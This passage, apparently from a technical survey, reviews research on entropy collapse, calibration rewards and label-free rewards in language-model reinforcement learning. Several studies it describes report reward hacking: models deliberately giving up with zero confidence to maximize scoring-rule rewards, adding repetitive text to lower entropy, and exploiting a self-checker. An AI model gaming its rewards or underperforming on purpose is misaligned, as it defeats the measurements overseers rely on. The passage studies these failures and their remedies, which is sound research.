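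When Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained on MATH, a set of competition problems, the conditional penalty allowed higher rewards than an ordinary KL penalty that preserved about as much variety among correct answers. But the conditional penalty depends on sampled answers. Once B's probability has fallen to 0.014, about 89 percent of groups of eight answers do not contain B, so the penalty cannot detect that B is missing from those groups.

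Another approach is to roll back after a collapse. *Long-MDR* monitors training and, when it detects a collapse, restores the policy and optimizer from an earlier checkpoint. Training then continues with a stronger entropy bonus (coefficient 0.005) and a learning rate reduced from 2×10⁻⁶ to 1.5×10⁻⁶. In the main run, a nine-billion-parameter research agent resumed from step 20. By step 25, its entropy had recovered and its validation score was higher than the original run's. This is weak evidence about right-or-wrong rewards, because it comes from one run with two simultaneous changes, and the rewards included partial credit from a language model. Rollback also discards the steps after the checkpoint, which is wasteful when each step takes a lot of compute.

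### Good accuracy at almost zero entropy

Jin and colleagues found that methods that kept more entropy did not consistently produce better models, which suggests that entropy does not measure useful exploration. The rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy during training was 0.42 on AIME 2024, −0.13 on another mathematics competition and −0.89 on a programming test.

Yu and colleagues compared six training methods on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, using the same 8,000 problems for each. With GTPO, a variant of GRPO, entropy was close to zero after a quarter of training. The resulting models still solved 61.0 and 71.0 percent of the 500 problems in MATH500 at the first attempt.

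The researchers also estimated how many solution strategies survived. They grouped correct and valid solutions by their main idea and counted the groups with the effective rank formula. Going from two equally common strategies to an 80/20 split lowers the count from 2 to 1.65, which is 82 percent of the original. Each cell below gives the result for the 3B model, then the 7B model.

| Method | MATH500, one attempt | MATH500, pass@64 | Strategies kept |
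|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6%, 36.0% | 92.8%, 94.8% | 100%, 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8%, 71.8% | 93.0%, 93.0% | 94.2%, 89.6% |
| DAPO | 64.4%, 77.2% | 91.2%, 92.6% | 91.1%, 88.8% |
| KL-Cov | 62.6%, 68.6% | 93.6%, 94.0% | 94.8%, 92.3% |
| EP-GRPO | 61.4%, 73.2% | 93.2%, 94.8% | 99.9%, 96.2% |
| GTPO | 61.0%, 71.0% | 85.6%, 89.6% | 83.7%, 85.9% |

GTPO lost the most entropy, ending near zero, but its accuracy at the first attempt was within 3 points of GRPO's, so entropy was a poor guide to accuracy here. The loss of entropy did coincide with a loss of coverage, as GTPO kept the fewest strategies and had the lowest pass@64, several points below the untrained models. Each result comes from a single run, and a language model judged whether solutions were valid.

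Yu and colleagues also found that failed answers had higher token entropy than successful ones in all 12 trained models. When they compared answers to the same questions, the difference was clear in ten of the 12. A policy can therefore meet an entropy floor by keeping entropy high on the problems it fails, while its correct answers become identical.

Low entropy can also make a model's confidence less informative. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probabilities of both correct and incorrect answers and narrowed the gap between them. A negative entropy bonus, which speeds up entropy collapse, worsened the effect, while a positive bonus reduced it.

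### A run that stopped giving answers

One run in the same comparison failed almost completely. With Clip-Cov, the 7B model solved 60.8 percent of MATH500 problems at step 3,600, 0.2 percent at step 4,000, and almost none after that. (The main results table gives 72.8 percent for step 3,600. The two figures are inconsistent, but the fall is nearly total with either.)

The model had stopped finishing its answers. Its outputs grew until they reached the length limit, and the share with a final answer in the required box fell from 95.2 to 1.0 percent. The checker scores only the boxed answer, so an unfinished solution gets 0 however good its reasoning is.

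Training cannot recover once nearly every answer fails. If each answer succeeds with probability 0.002, about 98 percent of groups of eight contain only wrong answers and so give no training signal. Clip-Cov cannot supply that signal, because it only blocks a few updates and does not pull the policy back toward longer-standing behaviors such as boxing the answer. Yu and colleagues report that most updates around the failure had no difference in reward and no token for Clip-Cov to block. They suggest that the failure sustained itself in this way, which makes it a collapse in training. This explains why training did not recover, but not why the outputs began to grow.

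### Telling convergence from collapse

The *Long-MDR* rule, which counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only if the outcome score is flat, compares moving averages over w updates. With H̄ for entropy and ā for the outcome score, it requires

H̄(u − w) − H̄(u) ≥ δ_H and |ā(u) − ā(u − w)| ≤ δ_a

at several checks in a row, where u is the current update and the two thresholds δ are positive. In the four-output example, this correctly separates the two parts of the fall. Entropy first drops from 1.28 to 0.50 while the reward rises from 0.5 to 1, which is convergence. If entropy then drops from 0.50 toward 0 while the reward stays at 1, the policy is only losing correct alternatives, and the rule detects it.

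The rule can miss other failures. If a policy loses nearly all its entropy while its score is still rising, little is left to lose when the score levels off, so the rule may never apply. It could miss GTPO's early fall for this reason. It would also miss the steepest part of the Clip-Cov failure, because a score that drops from 60.8 to 0.2 percent is not on a plateau. A separate alarm for falling scores, along with records of answer length and how many answers are complete, would have caught that run.

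Yu and colleagues define a policy as collapsed if it concentrates on far fewer valid strategies than it had at the start, and they consider the collapse harmful if coverage over many attempts or performance on unfamiliar problems also falls. This definition covers GTPO and excludes entropy that a policy loses by making fewer mistakes. Applying it takes a lot of work, since someone has to group solutions by strategy and check the grouping. Pass@64 is an easier substitute on problems with a reliable checker, but it counts a problem as solved whether the policy can produce solutions by one method or five.

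## Rewards for confidence and self-agreement

A checker that compares answers with known solutions grades them independently of the model. Some training methods instead reward the model for stating its confidence accurately, for agreeing with its other answers, or for being certain. The model's own output then partly determines how it is scored, so the model can raise its score without getting better at the task.

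### Scoring stated confidence

A *calibrated* model is right about 70 percent of the time when it states a confidence of 0.7. A reward for correctness alone doesn't encourage this, because it gives the same reward for a lucky guess as for a correct answer the model is sure of. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a seven-billion-parameter model that answered questions about sets of short passages. After training on correctness alone, the model was right 63.0 percent of the time. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.37.

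A *proper scoring rule* is a score whose expected value is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. The best known is the Brier score. As a reward it is −(q − c)², where q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability p and honestly reports q = p, its expected reward is

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

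A calibrated model's expected Brier reward is highest, at 0, when its probability p of answering correctly is 0 or 1. Certain failure therefore gets the same reward as certain success, and is much easier to achieve. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to zero, even though it had already been trained for correctness. It gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. If a model cannot be certain of any answer to a question, deliberate failure maximizes its reward, so this collapse is the optimal solution under the objective.

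Adding 1 for a correct answer changes the expected reward of an honest report to

p − p(1 − p) = p²

which rises with p. The *log score* is another proper scoring rule. It pays log q for a correct answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With the same bonus for correctness, an honest report earns

p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p) = p − H(p)

where H(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p.

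| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 0.65 | −0.23 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets a reward of exactly 0 in all three columns. Under the log score, that is better than an honest attempt whenever p is below about 0.65. The last column falls until p reaches 0.27, so a model that improves from being right 10 percent of the time to 20 percent loses reward. Between 0.27 and 0.65, the reward for an honest attempt rises with p but stays below 0.

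Damani and colleagues built a task in which the model is nearly always in this range. The model gets up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and must predict the next draw. It can instead answer −1 with a confidence of 0. After training with the log score, the model answered −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was 0 percent, but its Brier score and calibration error were both a perfect 0.00. Training with the Brier score gave an accuracy of 34.4 percent and a calibration error of 0.02.

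The prompt in this task mentioned the option of answering −1, which made the exploit easy to find. On the question-answering task, the log score did not cause a collapse. Its accuracy was 59.5 percent, compared with 62.1 percent for the Brier score, which also cut the calibration error to 0.03. Damani and colleagues think the outcome depends on the data and model size.

Training can also keep the calibration reward from affecting the answer. In another run, Damani and colleagues used the Brier score alone but applied it only to the part of the output that discusses and states the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0 percent, with a calibration error of 0.08. This works like a stop-gradient. Deliberate failure would still earn the highest reward, but the updates no longer push the answer toward it.

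### How large the bonus for correctness must be

Damani and colleagues prove that the bonus for a correct answer must be at least as large as the maximum amount by which the scoring rule's penalty for a correct answer can exceed its penalty for a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score, that difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is at most 1. For the log score, it is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Raising the bonus from 1 to 5 under the log score would lower the probability of being correct below which giving up earns more reward from 0.65 to about 0.02, but no finite bonus would reduce that threshold to zero.

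Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, extend this to rewards in which the bonus varies with confidence. Let f(c) be the reward for a correct answer with confidence c and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. A model gains nothing by failing on purpose, or by misreporting its confidence, exactly when

f′(c)/(c − 1) = g′(c)/c ≤ 0 for every c, and f(0) ≥ g(0)

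where f(0) and g(0) are the limits as c approaches 0. The first part makes honest reports optimal. The second requires a correct answer with almost no confidence to earn at least as much as a wrong one. With the Brier score multiplied by k, f(0) is 1 − k and g(0) is 0, so k can be at most 1. The log score fails because f(0) is minus infinity.

A reward can meet the condition and still severely penalize confident errors. One such reward gives c for a correct answer and c + log(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer at a confidence of 0.99 then scores about −3.6. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being correct has an expected reward of p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which always rises with p. Tan and colleagues found the exploit on practical datasets as well as toy tasks. On the practical datasets, models trained with rewards that fail the condition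 gave up on some questions but not others.

Limiting the range of the confidence also repairs the log score. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the confidence between ε and 1 − ε. Its reward is equivalent to the log score plus a bonus of log((1 − ε)/ε) for a correct answer. At ε = 0.01 the bonus is about 4.6, the smallest that satisfies Damani and colleagues' condition for that range.

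Wu and colleagues had first tried a more direct method based on an exam that penalizes guessing. A correct answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost t/(1 − t), with the threshold t stated in the prompt. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75 percent. The trained model largely ignored t and refused too often even at t = 0, where wrong answers have no penalty. One likely reason is that refusing is a good policy for a model that has not yet learned to use t. If its answer is right 30 percent of the time, refusing is better for 70 percent of the thresholds. When Wu and colleagues averaged a rescaled version of this reward over all thresholds, they got the same formula as correctness plus the Brier score.

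### A strict gap between right and wrong answers

When the reward combines correctness with the Brier score, a model that reports zero confidence gets a reward of 0 whether its answer is right or wrong. Giving up this way is not optimal, but the incentive to improve is weak when the model is rarely right. A calibrated model with accuracy p has an expected reward of p², so raising p from 0.05 to 0.10 increases the expected reward by only 0.0075, whereas a reward for correctness alone would increase by 0.05.

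Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, found that this matters in practice. They trained small models to answer questions with a search tool, and compared the Brier reward with one that enforces a gap:

correct: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

wrong: −β₂q²

Every correct answer earns at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, an honest report earns p + βp², so the slope with respect to p is at least 1 even when p is close to zero. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with the calibration error in brackets.

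| Model | Correctness alone | Plus Brier | Plus one-third of Brier | Strict gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 43.1% (0.53) | 22.3% (0.09) | 44.5% (0.31) | 45.5% (0.30) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61.1% (0.36) | 65.2% (0.22) | 67.7% (0.28) | 69.3% (0.24) |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.7% (0.45) | 28.5% (0.12) | 44.2% (0.27) | 45.5% (0.27) |

The full Brier reward gave the lowest calibration errors, but the two smaller models lost much of their accuracy with it. The 7B model kept its accuracy on these questions, as in the experiments of Damani and colleagues. On a harder set of facts it had not trained on, however, its accuracy fell from 40.7 to 24.4 percent. With the strict gap, its accuracy on the harder set was 40.9 percent. A zero gap therefore made honest effort optimal, but training did not always find it. The perceptron loss similarly permits a flat surface, which the hinge loss rules out.

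The gap matters more than the new formula. When β₁ = β₂ = β, the strict-gap reward equals (1 + β) times a correctness reward with a Brier term of weight β/(1 + β). Reducing the Brier term's weight to one-third also creates a gap, and it recovered nearly all of the accuracy. If β₁ and β₂ differ, honest confidence reports no longer maximize expected reward. With β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 1, a model that is right half the time gets the highest expected reward by reporting 0.67 confidence.

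### Labels that predict one another

Calibration rewards still need someone to know which answers are correct. *Internal coherence maximization* (ICM) does without this knowledge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use a pretrained model to label a set of claims as true or false, then fine-tune the model on those labels. The search looks for the labels with the highest score

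U = α Σ log P(label i | all the other labels) − (number of contradictions)

The first part is *mutual predictability*. For each claim, the researchers show the model all the other labelled claims and measure the probability it gives to that claim's label. They expect labels to predict one another well when the labels follow a single concept that the model already has, such as mathematical correctness.

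Labels also predict one another well when they are all the same. One example uses four claims from Wen and colleagues: that honesty is more harmless than lying, that lying is more harmless than honesty, and two similar claims about writing correct code and cheating on its tests. If a model predicted each label with probability 0.8 when the labels were right and 0.95 when all four were "True", the log-probabilities would sum to −0.89 and −0.21 respectively, so the useless all-"True" labelling would score higher.

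The contradiction count should prevent this, since lying and honesty cannot each be more harmless than the other, but in this example the penalty is far too small. The formula counts each of the two contradictions twice, for a total penalty of 4. With α = 50, the value Wen and colleagues begin with, the correct labels score −44.6 and the useless ones −14.3. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing U alone left many contradictions, so they added a repair step.

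The search starts from about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim and gives it the label with the highest probability under the model. It then repairs any contradiction by trying the consistent combinations of labels and choosing the one with the highest score. The search keeps the new labels if they score higher than the old ones, and otherwise keeps them with a probability that shrinks as the search goes on.

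Llama 3 models fine-tuned on these labels did about as well as models fine-tuned on known labels, and much better than probes trained with CCS.

| Task | Known or human labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
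| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% | |

In the third row, the comparison labels came from one person per item, and the test used the majority opinion of four people. In the last row, people who attempted the task were right only 60 percent of the time. Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model for Claude 4 Sonnet on ICM labels. On average, the resulting assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code.

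### What the constraints leave open

Without the constraints, ICM almost always gave every item the same label when comparing replies, but rarely when judging common misconceptions. The two tasks also use different constraints. The constraint for replies is that "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". If exactly one of these claims must be true, ICM cannot give every item the same label.

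For solutions and factual answers, the constraint is that two different answers to the same question cannot both be true. This rules out labelling everything "True", but not labelling everything "False", which is just as predictable. The good results on these tasks must therefore depend partly on the model and the search, which usually avoided the all-"False" solution. Requiring one true answer per question would exclude that solution too, but only if every set of candidates contains a correct answer.

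As with CCS, banning constant labels completely would still leave many wrong solutions, such as "the longer reply is better". Only mutual predictability separates such rules from the intended one, and it favours whichever concept is most prominent in the model. Wen and colleagues confirmed this with pairs of poems in which the preferred poem always contained the word "sun" and the other did not. ICM did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem is unrelated to the sun.

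That failure is harmless, since nobody would expect a model to guess an arbitrary taste. It is more serious when something other than truth is prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several methods, including CCS and a method similar to ICM that needs less compute. In the ICM-like method, a model relabels a dataset over several rounds, using its previous labels as examples. One dataset contained politicians' statements, each labeled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Most methods recovered the political leaning even when the prompt was about accuracy.

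Canavan and colleagues also tested the detection of malicious commands with training sets that were 50, 99 or 100 percent safe. When every command is safe, labelling them all safe is correct, so a rule that forces the labels to vary would create errors. A third test mixed mathematics with political value judgements, which have no true or false label, to see whether confidence would drop on the value judgements. None of the methods did reliably well on these three challenges. Combining several predictors, or adding labelled examples from an easier task, helped only in part.

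### Rewarding agreement and certainty

ICM fixes its labels before training the model on them, but in reinforcement learning the labels can change with the policy. The most common method is *majority voting*, in which the policy answers each question several times and every answer that matches the most frequent one earns a reward of 1. Other methods reward the policy for being certain.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared five such rewards. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each reward on the same 17,000 mathematics problems, tuning the settings separately for each.

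| Reward | What earns a high reward | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | matching the most common final answer | slow decline |
| Self-certainty | next-token probabilities far from uniform, on average | slow decline |
| Token-level entropy | low average entropy per token | repetition |
| Trajectory-level entropy | high average log-probability per token | repetition |
| Probability | high product of all token probabilities | very short answers |

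The formulas explain the last three failures. If every token has probability 0.9, a ten-token answer has probability 0.35 and a 100-token answer 0.00003, so the policy gets a higher reward for shorter answers. Averaging over tokens removes this incentive but lets the policy raise its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose a 50-token answer has an average entropy of 0.6. If the policy then repeats a phrase for 450 tokens with an entropy of 0.01 each, the average drops to 0.07 and the reward improves, even though the policy is no surer of its answer.

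Majority voting and self-certainty were the most stable rewards and did not collapse within one pass through the data. At first, training with majority voting matched or exceeded training on the true answers. Later, its reward kept rising while accuracy on three mathematics competitions fell.

He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Some of these greatly affected when training degraded, but it eventually did under nearly all settings. When they combined the most stable choices, training still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

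### Why tuning only delayed the collapse

A policy that always gives the same answer to a question earns the full majority-vote reward, even if the answer is wrong. This is collapse among ties, and the policy's starting preference determines which answer it settles on. If the current policy serves as the reference model, the ideal update with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). Suppose the most common answer is wrong and has a probability of 0.40, while the correct answer has a probability of 0.30. With β = 1, repeated updates give the following probabilities.

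| Ideal updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1, provided the majority never changes and each update increases its share. Smaller steps or a larger β slow the convergence but do not change the limit. With a fixed reference model, the ideal policy would still favor the wrong answer, but with a probability of 0.64.

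He and colleagues trained a model on each of 25 problems separately, using trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only increased the model's confidence in the answer that was already most likely. In the other three, the most likely answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. Gains therefore come mainly from problems where the model's most likely answer is already right.

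Sharpening alone does not explain how far accuracy falls. If the majority answer is right on 60 percent of problems, and training makes every majority answer certain, accuracy should settle at 60 percent. Because the theorem treats each problem separately, it also cannot explain why 600 steps of training were stable on 32 or 128 problems but led to collapse on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps on 32 problems, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.057, about half the figure for 512 problems.

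Small training sets were safe even with bad labels. He and colleagues chose 32 problems for which the majority answer was nearly always wrong. The model became certain of those wrong answers, yet its scores on two mathematics competitions improved. Majority voting may therefore be a reasonable way to adapt a model to a few dozen test questions, although the evidence comes mostly from one small model.

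### Collapse that spreads between problems

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains the effect of dataset size by the weights that problems share. Suppose each of N problems has two possible answers, plus and minus, and write the log-odds of "plus" on problem i as

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Each problem i has its own number uᵢ, while all problems share v, which might represent a general leaning toward one answer. The strength of the sharing is λ. At the start, half the problems lean toward plus and half toward minus, so their pushes on v cancel.

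This balance is unstable. If v drifts slightly upward by chance, the model becomes slightly more likely to answer "plus" on every problem. "Plus" then wins more votes, which push v further up. With three votes per problem, the drift grows while the probability of "plus" on each problem is between 21 and 79 percent. Training also makes the model more certain of its answer to each problem, which eventually stops the drift. The result depends on which process is faster. Each draw updates v, but training visits any one problem only once in N draws. With more problems, the probabilities therefore stay in that range for longer, and v has more time to grow.

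In Ding's simulations, collapse became likely above a critical number of problems,

N ≈ 2.64/(λ²G)

where G is larger when the model starts out less certain. At λ = 0.1, with a 62 percent chance of the preferred answer, G is 0.51 and the formula gives about 510 problems. The simulated value was 536. Doubling λ would cut the number to about 130. In runs that collapsed, the majority-vote reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 percent, because every problem had ended up with the same answer.

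Ding also trained a small network to decide which of two groups of three digits has the larger sum. One version had to reverse its answer when the two groups swapped places, which ruled out a shared bias toward plus, and it never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias back in, collapse returned, and with a strong enough bias it happened in almost every run. This is good evidence that the shared bias causes collapse, at least in small networks. The formula is less reliable for these networks. In one setting where the starting network seemed safe, 17 of 42 runs still collapsed. Ding did not test pretrained language models.

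A natural remedy is to reward variety across problems. Ding added a bonus for the entropy of the answers pooled over a batch, which is highest when half are plus and half are minus. In the simulations, a weight above 0.5 prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the network, the answers stayed balanced but accuracy still fell to chance, because training settled on a different shared rule that split the problems evenly but was unrelated to the digits. Like a variance floor on embeddings, the bonus does not require the variation to depend on the input in a useful way.

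### External checks

The alternative is to base the reward on something the policy cannot change by becoming more certain. This is easiest when an answer is hard to find but simple to check. A program can run code against tests, a proof assistant can verify a proof, and numerical evaluation can test a proposed integral. The policy may still lose entropy by favoring some correct answers over others, but it gets no reward for agreeing on a wrong one.

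He and colleagues had the model check its own solutions to the Countdown puzzle, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, for example 3, 5 and 8 to make 23. Finding 3 × 5 + 8 takes some search, while checking it takes one line of arithmetic. The model wrote a solution and was then prompted to judge whether it was correct. Models trained this way reached higher accuracy than models rewarded for low trajectory-level entropy. Around step 200 the self-assigned rewards became less accurate as the policy exploited the checker, but they then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising.

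This check is only partly external, because the same weights produce both the answer and the verdict. Its success also depended on how well the model followed instructions. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-1.7B improved from just over 60 percent to over 80 percent with either of two checking prompts, while the base model learned with only one. A calculator would have given exact verdicts in every case, but no such tool exists for judging whether advice is honest or a summary is fair, the kinds of judgement for which label-free training would be most useful.
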